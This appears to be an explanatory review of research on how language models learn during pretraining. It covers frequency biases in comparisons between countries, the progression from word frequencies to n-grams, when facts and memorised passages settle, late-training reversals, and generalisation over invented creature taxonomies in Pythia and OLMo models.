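The developers of Pythia and OLMo-2 published the training text and a series of checkpoints as well as the finished models. Researchers can therefore count how often the name "Luxembourg" had appeared in the training text by a given step, and test what the model predicted about Luxembourg at that step. They can then check whether large models learn features in the same order as small ones, and whether frequent features come first.

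Observing a training run cannot by itself show what causes the order, because many things change at once. The model trains on more mentions of every country, the learning rate changes and new attention patterns form. If a bias towards famous countries fades while knowledge of geography grows, either change could have caused the other, or a third could have caused both. To identify the cause, researchers have to change the data and train again. Few can afford to do this with a 32-billion-parameter model, but a short run with a 163-million-parameter model takes about two hours on four graphics processors. For models in between, researchers can continue training from a checkpoint on altered data.

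### Which of two countries is larger

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, combined experiments on small models with observation of large ones. They asked models to complete sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". A model might choose France because the training text mentions it about three times as often as Brazil, or because the sentence names it first. A model that reliably chooses Brazil in either order must have learned something about the countries' sizes.

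Large countries tend to be mentioned more often, so the number of mentions helps predict a country's area. The correlation between the two is 0.62 on logarithmic scales.

To see which clue best explained a model's choices at each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of choosing the first country = a + b × log(mentions of first ÷ mentions of second) + c × log(area of first ÷ area of second)

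The mentions are those the model had seen by that checkpoint. The constant a measures a preference for the first or second position. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for France could not be mistaken for a preference for the first position. The researchers also tried other features, such as population and how often two countries occur together, but the three used here gave the best fit.

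They scored each feature by how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices without it. If the full regression predicts 90% of choices and the version without mentions predicts 75%, mentions score 15 percentage points. Because mentions and area are correlated, each can partly stand in for the other, so this method may understate how much both contribute. A high score shows only that a feature predicts the choices, and the model may not contain anything like a count of mentions.

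### Changing the training data

The small models had 163 million parameters and made two passes over about a billion tokens, mostly from the OLMo-2 training text. Ordinary text alone did not teach them the task, so the researchers replaced a small share of it with correct comparisons, worded exactly like the test questions:

| Share of comparisons in the data | What predicted the model's choices |
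|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

In all four conditions, the influence of frequency peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The comparisons therefore did not cause this temporary influence, but they determined whether the model ever moved beyond relying on position.

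To test whether a model would just memorise the comparisons, Chan and colleagues trained another model on data with 1% comparisons but withheld a fifth of all country pairs. Area became about as important for the withheld pairs as for the others, so the model had not just stored a list of pairs. However, each country appeared in many other comparisons, and the model could have worked out a ranking from those without learning any areas from ordinary text.

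The researchers then changed how often each country appeared, keeping the share of comparisons at 0.1%. In the original mixture, the most common country was mentioned about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. When they evened out country mentions in both the ordinary text and the comparisons, this ratio fell to 11. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and area became important earlier and had a stronger effect than in any other version. When they evened out only the comparisons, the frequency phase remained strong.

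This is good evidence that uneven mentions cause the early bias, at least in small models. The reason the models learned the task faster is less clear, because the researchers had to pick different passages to even out the mentions, and this also changed the topics of the text. The results also varied between tasks. For questions about which of two people was born later, how often a person appeared in the comparisons mattered more than how often they appeared in ordinary text, perhaps because ordinary text mentions these people much less often than countries.

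In the biography experiments, by contrast, moderately uneven frequencies shortened the plateau before the model learned facts. The two findings may be compatible, because a comparison requires knowledge of two countries, so poor knowledge of one rare country can cause errors on many questions. The countries' natural frequencies were also more uneven than the frequencies that worked best for biographies, with a ratio of most common to rarest about three times as large.

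### The same order in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo-2 models, which had no added comparisons in their training data. In the question about area, frequency came first and position second in all four. Only the two largest models went on to use area:

| Model | When area became important | Accuracy at the end of main pretraining |
|---|---|---|
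| OLMo-2 1B | Never | 61% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Never | 65% |
| OLMo-2 13B | About 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| OLMo-2 32B | About 400 billion tokens | 85% |

The first public checkpoint of the 1B model comes after about 3 billion tokens, which could be too late to catch the start of the frequency phase. The researchers therefore repeated the first 1,000 steps of its training. Frequency was the most important feature from step 200 onwards in seven of nine comparison tasks.

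Chan and colleagues suggest that the model relies in each phase on whichever useful feature is easiest for it at that stage, and that later strategies eventually reduce the loss more. The move from frequency to position doesn't fit this explanation well on the comparison task alone, where the 7B model's accuracy fell from 68% at 17 billion tokens to 46% at 101 billion. Always choosing the same position gets exactly half the questions right, which is worse than choosing the more common name. The preference for a position may be a side effect of something that helps with other text, such as learning to copy words from the prompt. They leave this question to future work.

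They also tested the 32B model on all nine tasks, which included the populations of US states, the box office of films and the founding years of universities. Each task had two versions, one asking for the larger value and one for the smaller. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. The early preference for common names therefore does not seem to come from partial knowledge of the answers.

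The later phases were less regular. A phase was missing on some tasks, and the 32B model never properly learned other tasks. When asked which of two universities had more students, it still chose whichever came first in 37% of pairs at the end of pretraining. When two phases both appeared, they mostly came in the expected order.

The small models never fully lost their frequency bias. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. We would expect this if a name's frequency keeps adding to its logit after the model has learned the facts, although we cannot tell from the regression whether the model works this way internally.

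Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence about the data at OLMo-2's scale. Their small experiments make it plausible that uneven mentions cause the early bias at that scale too, but a larger model might have the same bias for another reason.

### From common words to longer sequences

The order is more consistent for ordinary words than for comparisons. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed about 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave a word with the word's n-gram probability, which is based on how often the word follows the preceding n − 1 words in a large body of text. For n = 1 this is the word's overall frequency, and for n = 2 it is its bigram probability.

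The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then bigrams, and so on up to sequences of five words, the longest tested. As the resemblance to longer sequences grew, the resemblance to shorter ones declined, especially in larger models. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network) all showed this progression. The theory of the first training steps only partly matches it, because the theory says models learn mainly bigrams at first, with no earlier stage for overall word frequency.

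Because frequent words also tend to have high n-gram probabilities, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the models' log probabilities from three variables: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The weights on frequency and similarity rose at first. Then the weight on frequency fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and finally all three levelled off. At its best, early in training, the regression explained between 86 and 98% of the variation in log probabilities. It later explained less, but still more than 50% even for the largest models.

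Even in the last phase, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified. This resembles the lasting frequency bias in the comparison task.

However, the study provides little evidence about memorised facts, because it used only sentences with no capitalised word after the first, which excludes most names of people and places. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. In addition, a model can give nearly the same probabilities as an n-gram table without containing one.

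### When facts and their components settle

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 facts through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B, a model from the generation before OLMo-2. For some facts, the answer was a person's name, such as the director of a film. For the others, it was usually a place, but sometimes a language or a sport.

Accuracy first reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for the second group and after 293 billion for names. Fairly early in training, the right name was often among the model's ten best candidates but not first. This fits the biography experiments, where models learned which answers were possible before they learned which belonged to whom. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer because the training text contains more prominent people than places, which leaves more candidates. But they did not match the facts by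 how often each appeared, so names could also take longer because the facts involving them are rarer.

To see which components supported each prediction, the researchers traced it backwards through the network and kept every component whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The number of attention heads involved rose from 113 of 1,024 in the first snapshot to 423 in the final model. The number of heads that contributed to answers about only a few facts rose from 11 to 99, and such a head kept its role from one snapshot to the next only 48% of the time.

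Some of this turnover may come from the method, because a head close to the threshold can cross it after a tiny change. The set of these heads also overlapped little between the last intermediate snapshot and the final model (0.2, where 1 means identical). But more than two thirds of training took place between the two, so the low overlap is weak evidence of rapid change.

MLP layers looked much more stable. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this could be misleading, since they treated each layer as one component and used a stricter threshold for layers than for heads. If a fact moved to different neurons within the same layer, their method would not detect the change. Activation patching would have tested whether the answers depended on these components, but it required too much compute to run on 40 snapshots of a model this size.

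### Memorising passages while learning language

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that Pythia learned the general patterns of language and memorised particular passages in parallel, although distinct training phases might suggest that memorisation comes later.

For each model size, they used 128 passages. The finished model could recite 32 tokens exactly from 64 of them, but not from the other 64. Half of the passages in each group occurred more than five times in the training data, and the rest occurred up to five times.

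In Pythia-1B, the loss on frequent memorised passages separated from the loss on other passages by step 256 of 143,000, and the loss on rare memorised passages did so by about step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages correctly, almost twice the share for other passages. Its score on a grammar test levelled off at around the same time, so the model was already memorising passages while it was still learning basic grammar.

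The early separation of the rare passages needs another explanation, though. If copies are spread evenly through training, a passage that occurs five times has only about a 3.5% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps, so the model had not seen most of these passages by then. They were probably easier to predict from the start, perhaps because the training data contained similar text. The evidence for parallel development is stronger for the frequent passages.

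Eichin and colleagues also examined how training updates affect a passage. They split the change in its loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest. It is positive if the update helps the model predict the passage, and negative if it makes the prediction worse.

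Alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise when the update came from the passage itself. When the update came from other text, alignment was negative for the frequent memorised passages from step 256 onwards, but close to zero for the rare ones. Other training text thus tends to overwrite the frequent passages, which would explain why they have to be repeated during training. It hardly disturbs the rare ones, so the model can memorise them from a few appearances.

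The researchers simulated these updates because the Pythia checkpoints do not include the optimiser's state. They inserted the passages into a batch of training text and calculated a single step. They left out momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, and estimated how the optimiser would scale each weight's update. A checkpoint's simulated response to a passage may therefore differ from what happened in the original run.

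Setting a very small fraction of the weights to zero stopped the models from reciting the passages, with little effect on the loss for other text. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling one attention head was enough. This does not show that those weights store the passages, because the recitation test requires all 32 tokens to be correct. A model that still predicts each token correctly 90% of the time would pass only about 3% of the time. A single head is also more likely to be part of a mechanism that many passages share than to store them all.

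### Sudden reversals late in training

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports large reversals in OLMo3 and Apertus, two newer families of open models, although the idea of training phases also suggests that a model keeps a better strategy once it has learned it. One test gives the model a series of sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then asks for 68 − 60. If the list has reached 3, a model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the sum answers 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

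Another test uses prompts that contradict memorised associations. The examples in the prompt label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", and the model has to follow this reversed rule for a new review. The usual labels compete with the reversed ones much as "Warsaw" competes with "London", but here models repeatedly switched between the two sets of labels from checkpoint to checkpoint during training.

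Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable over the same period. The reversals also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so they are not an artefact of scoring answers as simply right or wrong. One further training step barely changed the behaviour, even with a high learning rate, but this test is less conclusive than the others because the collapse above took place over some 20 billion tokens. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

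They favour the explanation that general mechanisms and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data can shift the model towards one or the other. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on data from periods that had favoured either pattern-matching or doing the sum. Each selection moved the model steadily towards the intended behaviour, while with random data it kept fluctuating between the two. This supports the claim about recent data, but they tested only one task and did not measure capacity.

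In mode-hopping, the whole model does not switch at once, although the name may suggest that it does. A checkpoint that followed the reversed labels on one set of film reviews often failed to do so on another. Across checkpoints, the correlation between scores on two such datasets was only 0.43, but scores on different datasets tended to agree more in larger models.

The use of stored facts seems to fluctuate too. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could identify Hitler from a list of ordinary biographical details about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The model had probably not lost the facts, because accuracy kept recovering. There were only five follow-up questions, so a change on one could move the score by 20 points.

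A collapse as short as the one in OLMo3 could be missing from the phases seen in OLMo-2. Late in training, the checkpoints that Chan and colleagues used were about 500 billion tokens apart, so a collapse that short would usually fall between two of them.

### Larger models and shared structure

Mathematical work on deep linear networks predicts that training will produce similar internal vectors for things that share many properties. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested this by continuing to train Pythia and OLMo 2 with invented facts added to the data. The facts described eight made-up creatures arranged in a family tree, with closer relatives sharing more properties. The text stated each creature's properties but never mentioned the tree.

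One creature also had a property that the text did not give to any other. If the model had learned the tree, it should consider this property more likely for the creature's closest relative than properties known only from more distant creatures. The researchers measured the difference in log probability:

advantage = log probability of the close relative's property − average log probability of the distant creatures' properties

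The advantage was positive, and removing the shared properties from the training text eliminated it. Grouping the internal vectors by similarity also reconstructed the whole tree exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in Pythia-160M. The prediction from linear networks therefore holds in these transformers, at least for a small and perfectly regular tree.

Model size had a less expected effect. With the same added text, larger Pythia models memorised the stated facts faster but extended properties to close relatives less. The advantage for close relatives was largest in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and was larger in OLMo 2 1B than in the 7B version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each fact separately before grouping the creatures helps. For a small model, learning the groups may be easier than storing each fact separately.

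The models differed in more than size, since each kept the learning rate from its original training. A smaller advantage isn't necessarily a fault, because the text mentioned the close relative thousands of times without ever giving it the special property, and a model that predicts this text well should not predict that the relative has it. The experiment also used the same amount of data for every model, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. More training before the invented facts were introduced increased the advantage rather than reducing it.

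The added facts appeared in every batch for 5,000 steps, much more often than a rare fact appears in ordinary text. In preliminary tests with sparser exposure, the models did not memorise the facts at all. Once the researchers stopped adding them, both the facts and the generalisation faded within a few hundred steps.

### Which predictions hold up

The evidence from larger models is strongest for the order of learning and weaker for the causes behind it:

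| Prediction from theory or small models | Evidence from larger models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency and short sequences come first | Same order in models with up to 12 billion parameters | Confirmed |
| Uneven mentions cause an early preference for common names | Preference found in models with up to 32 billion parameters, cause tested only in small ones | Partly confirmed |
| Models learn which answers are possible before they learn the fact | Right names reach the top ten before first place, but the first snapshot comes after 20 billion tokens | Partly confirmed |
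| Early weights reflect simple text statistics | Close match early in Pythia-1.4B, which later fades | Partly confirmed |
| Things that share properties get similar vectors | Found for eight invented creatures in a model with a billion parameters | Partly confirmed |
| Learning where to attend delays the learning of facts | Attention heads change during training, but no test of whether this causes the delay | Untested |
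| Good alternative clues leave the memory of a fact weak | No experiment that varies the clues for the same fact | Untested |

The last prediction matters most for how memorised facts coexist with other features. Existing checkpoints are not enough to test it, because facts that a model could guess from other clues may also differ from other facts in how often they appear and how they are worded. An experiment could add invented people to continued training, as Sobotka and colleagues did with creatures, and give only some of them surnames that suggest their nationality. If the theory is right, the model should remember the nationalities of people with such surnames less well when a question leaves out the surname.

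### Forecasting which passages a model will memorise

Predicting the order in which features appear is easier than predicting what a model will do with a particular passage. A 2023 study tested whether smaller or partly trained models could be used to predict which passages a large model would memorise, given a known dataset in a known order, without training the full model. The partly trained models gave better forecasts, but neither approach worked well enough. Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe the question as still open in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026).

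The number of times a passage is repeated in training is not enough to predict whether a model will memorise it, because timing also matters. Pythia's developers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text from late in training. Their first tests found no such effect, but later studies with better methods did. Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that models absorb text most readily between 10 and 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Earlier in training, a model may not yet have learned enough about language to store a passage efficiently. Later training also matters, because the model gradually forgets passages that are not repeated. No theory yet combines these influences to predict whether a model will memorise a particular passage.

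In the work on Pythia's updates, a simple classifier that used the loss on a passage together with the alignment and sensitivity measures identified memorised passages with 90.6% accuracy at step 10,000 of Pythia-1B, and 96.1% at step 40,000. With the loss alone, accuracy at step 10,000 was 84.4%. But half of the 128 passages in this test were memorised, a much larger share than in ordinary training data, so these accuracies may not carry over to ordinary training.

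Suppose that a model memorises 100 out of 10,000 passages and a classifier is right 90% of the time for both memorised and unmemorised passages. It will flag 90 of the memorised passages but also 990 of the others, so only one in twelve flagged passages will be memorised. The method also requires a partly trained copy of the large model, and Eichin and colleagues say calculating their measures for the whole dataset would be infeasible.

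The outcome being predicted, whether a model memorises a passage, is itself uncertain for some passages. When Eichin and colleagues repeated an earlier study's test, between 10 and 20% of the passages that study had listed as memorised failed. They attribute this mainly to small numerical differences between computer set-ups, which can change one token and so break an exact match.
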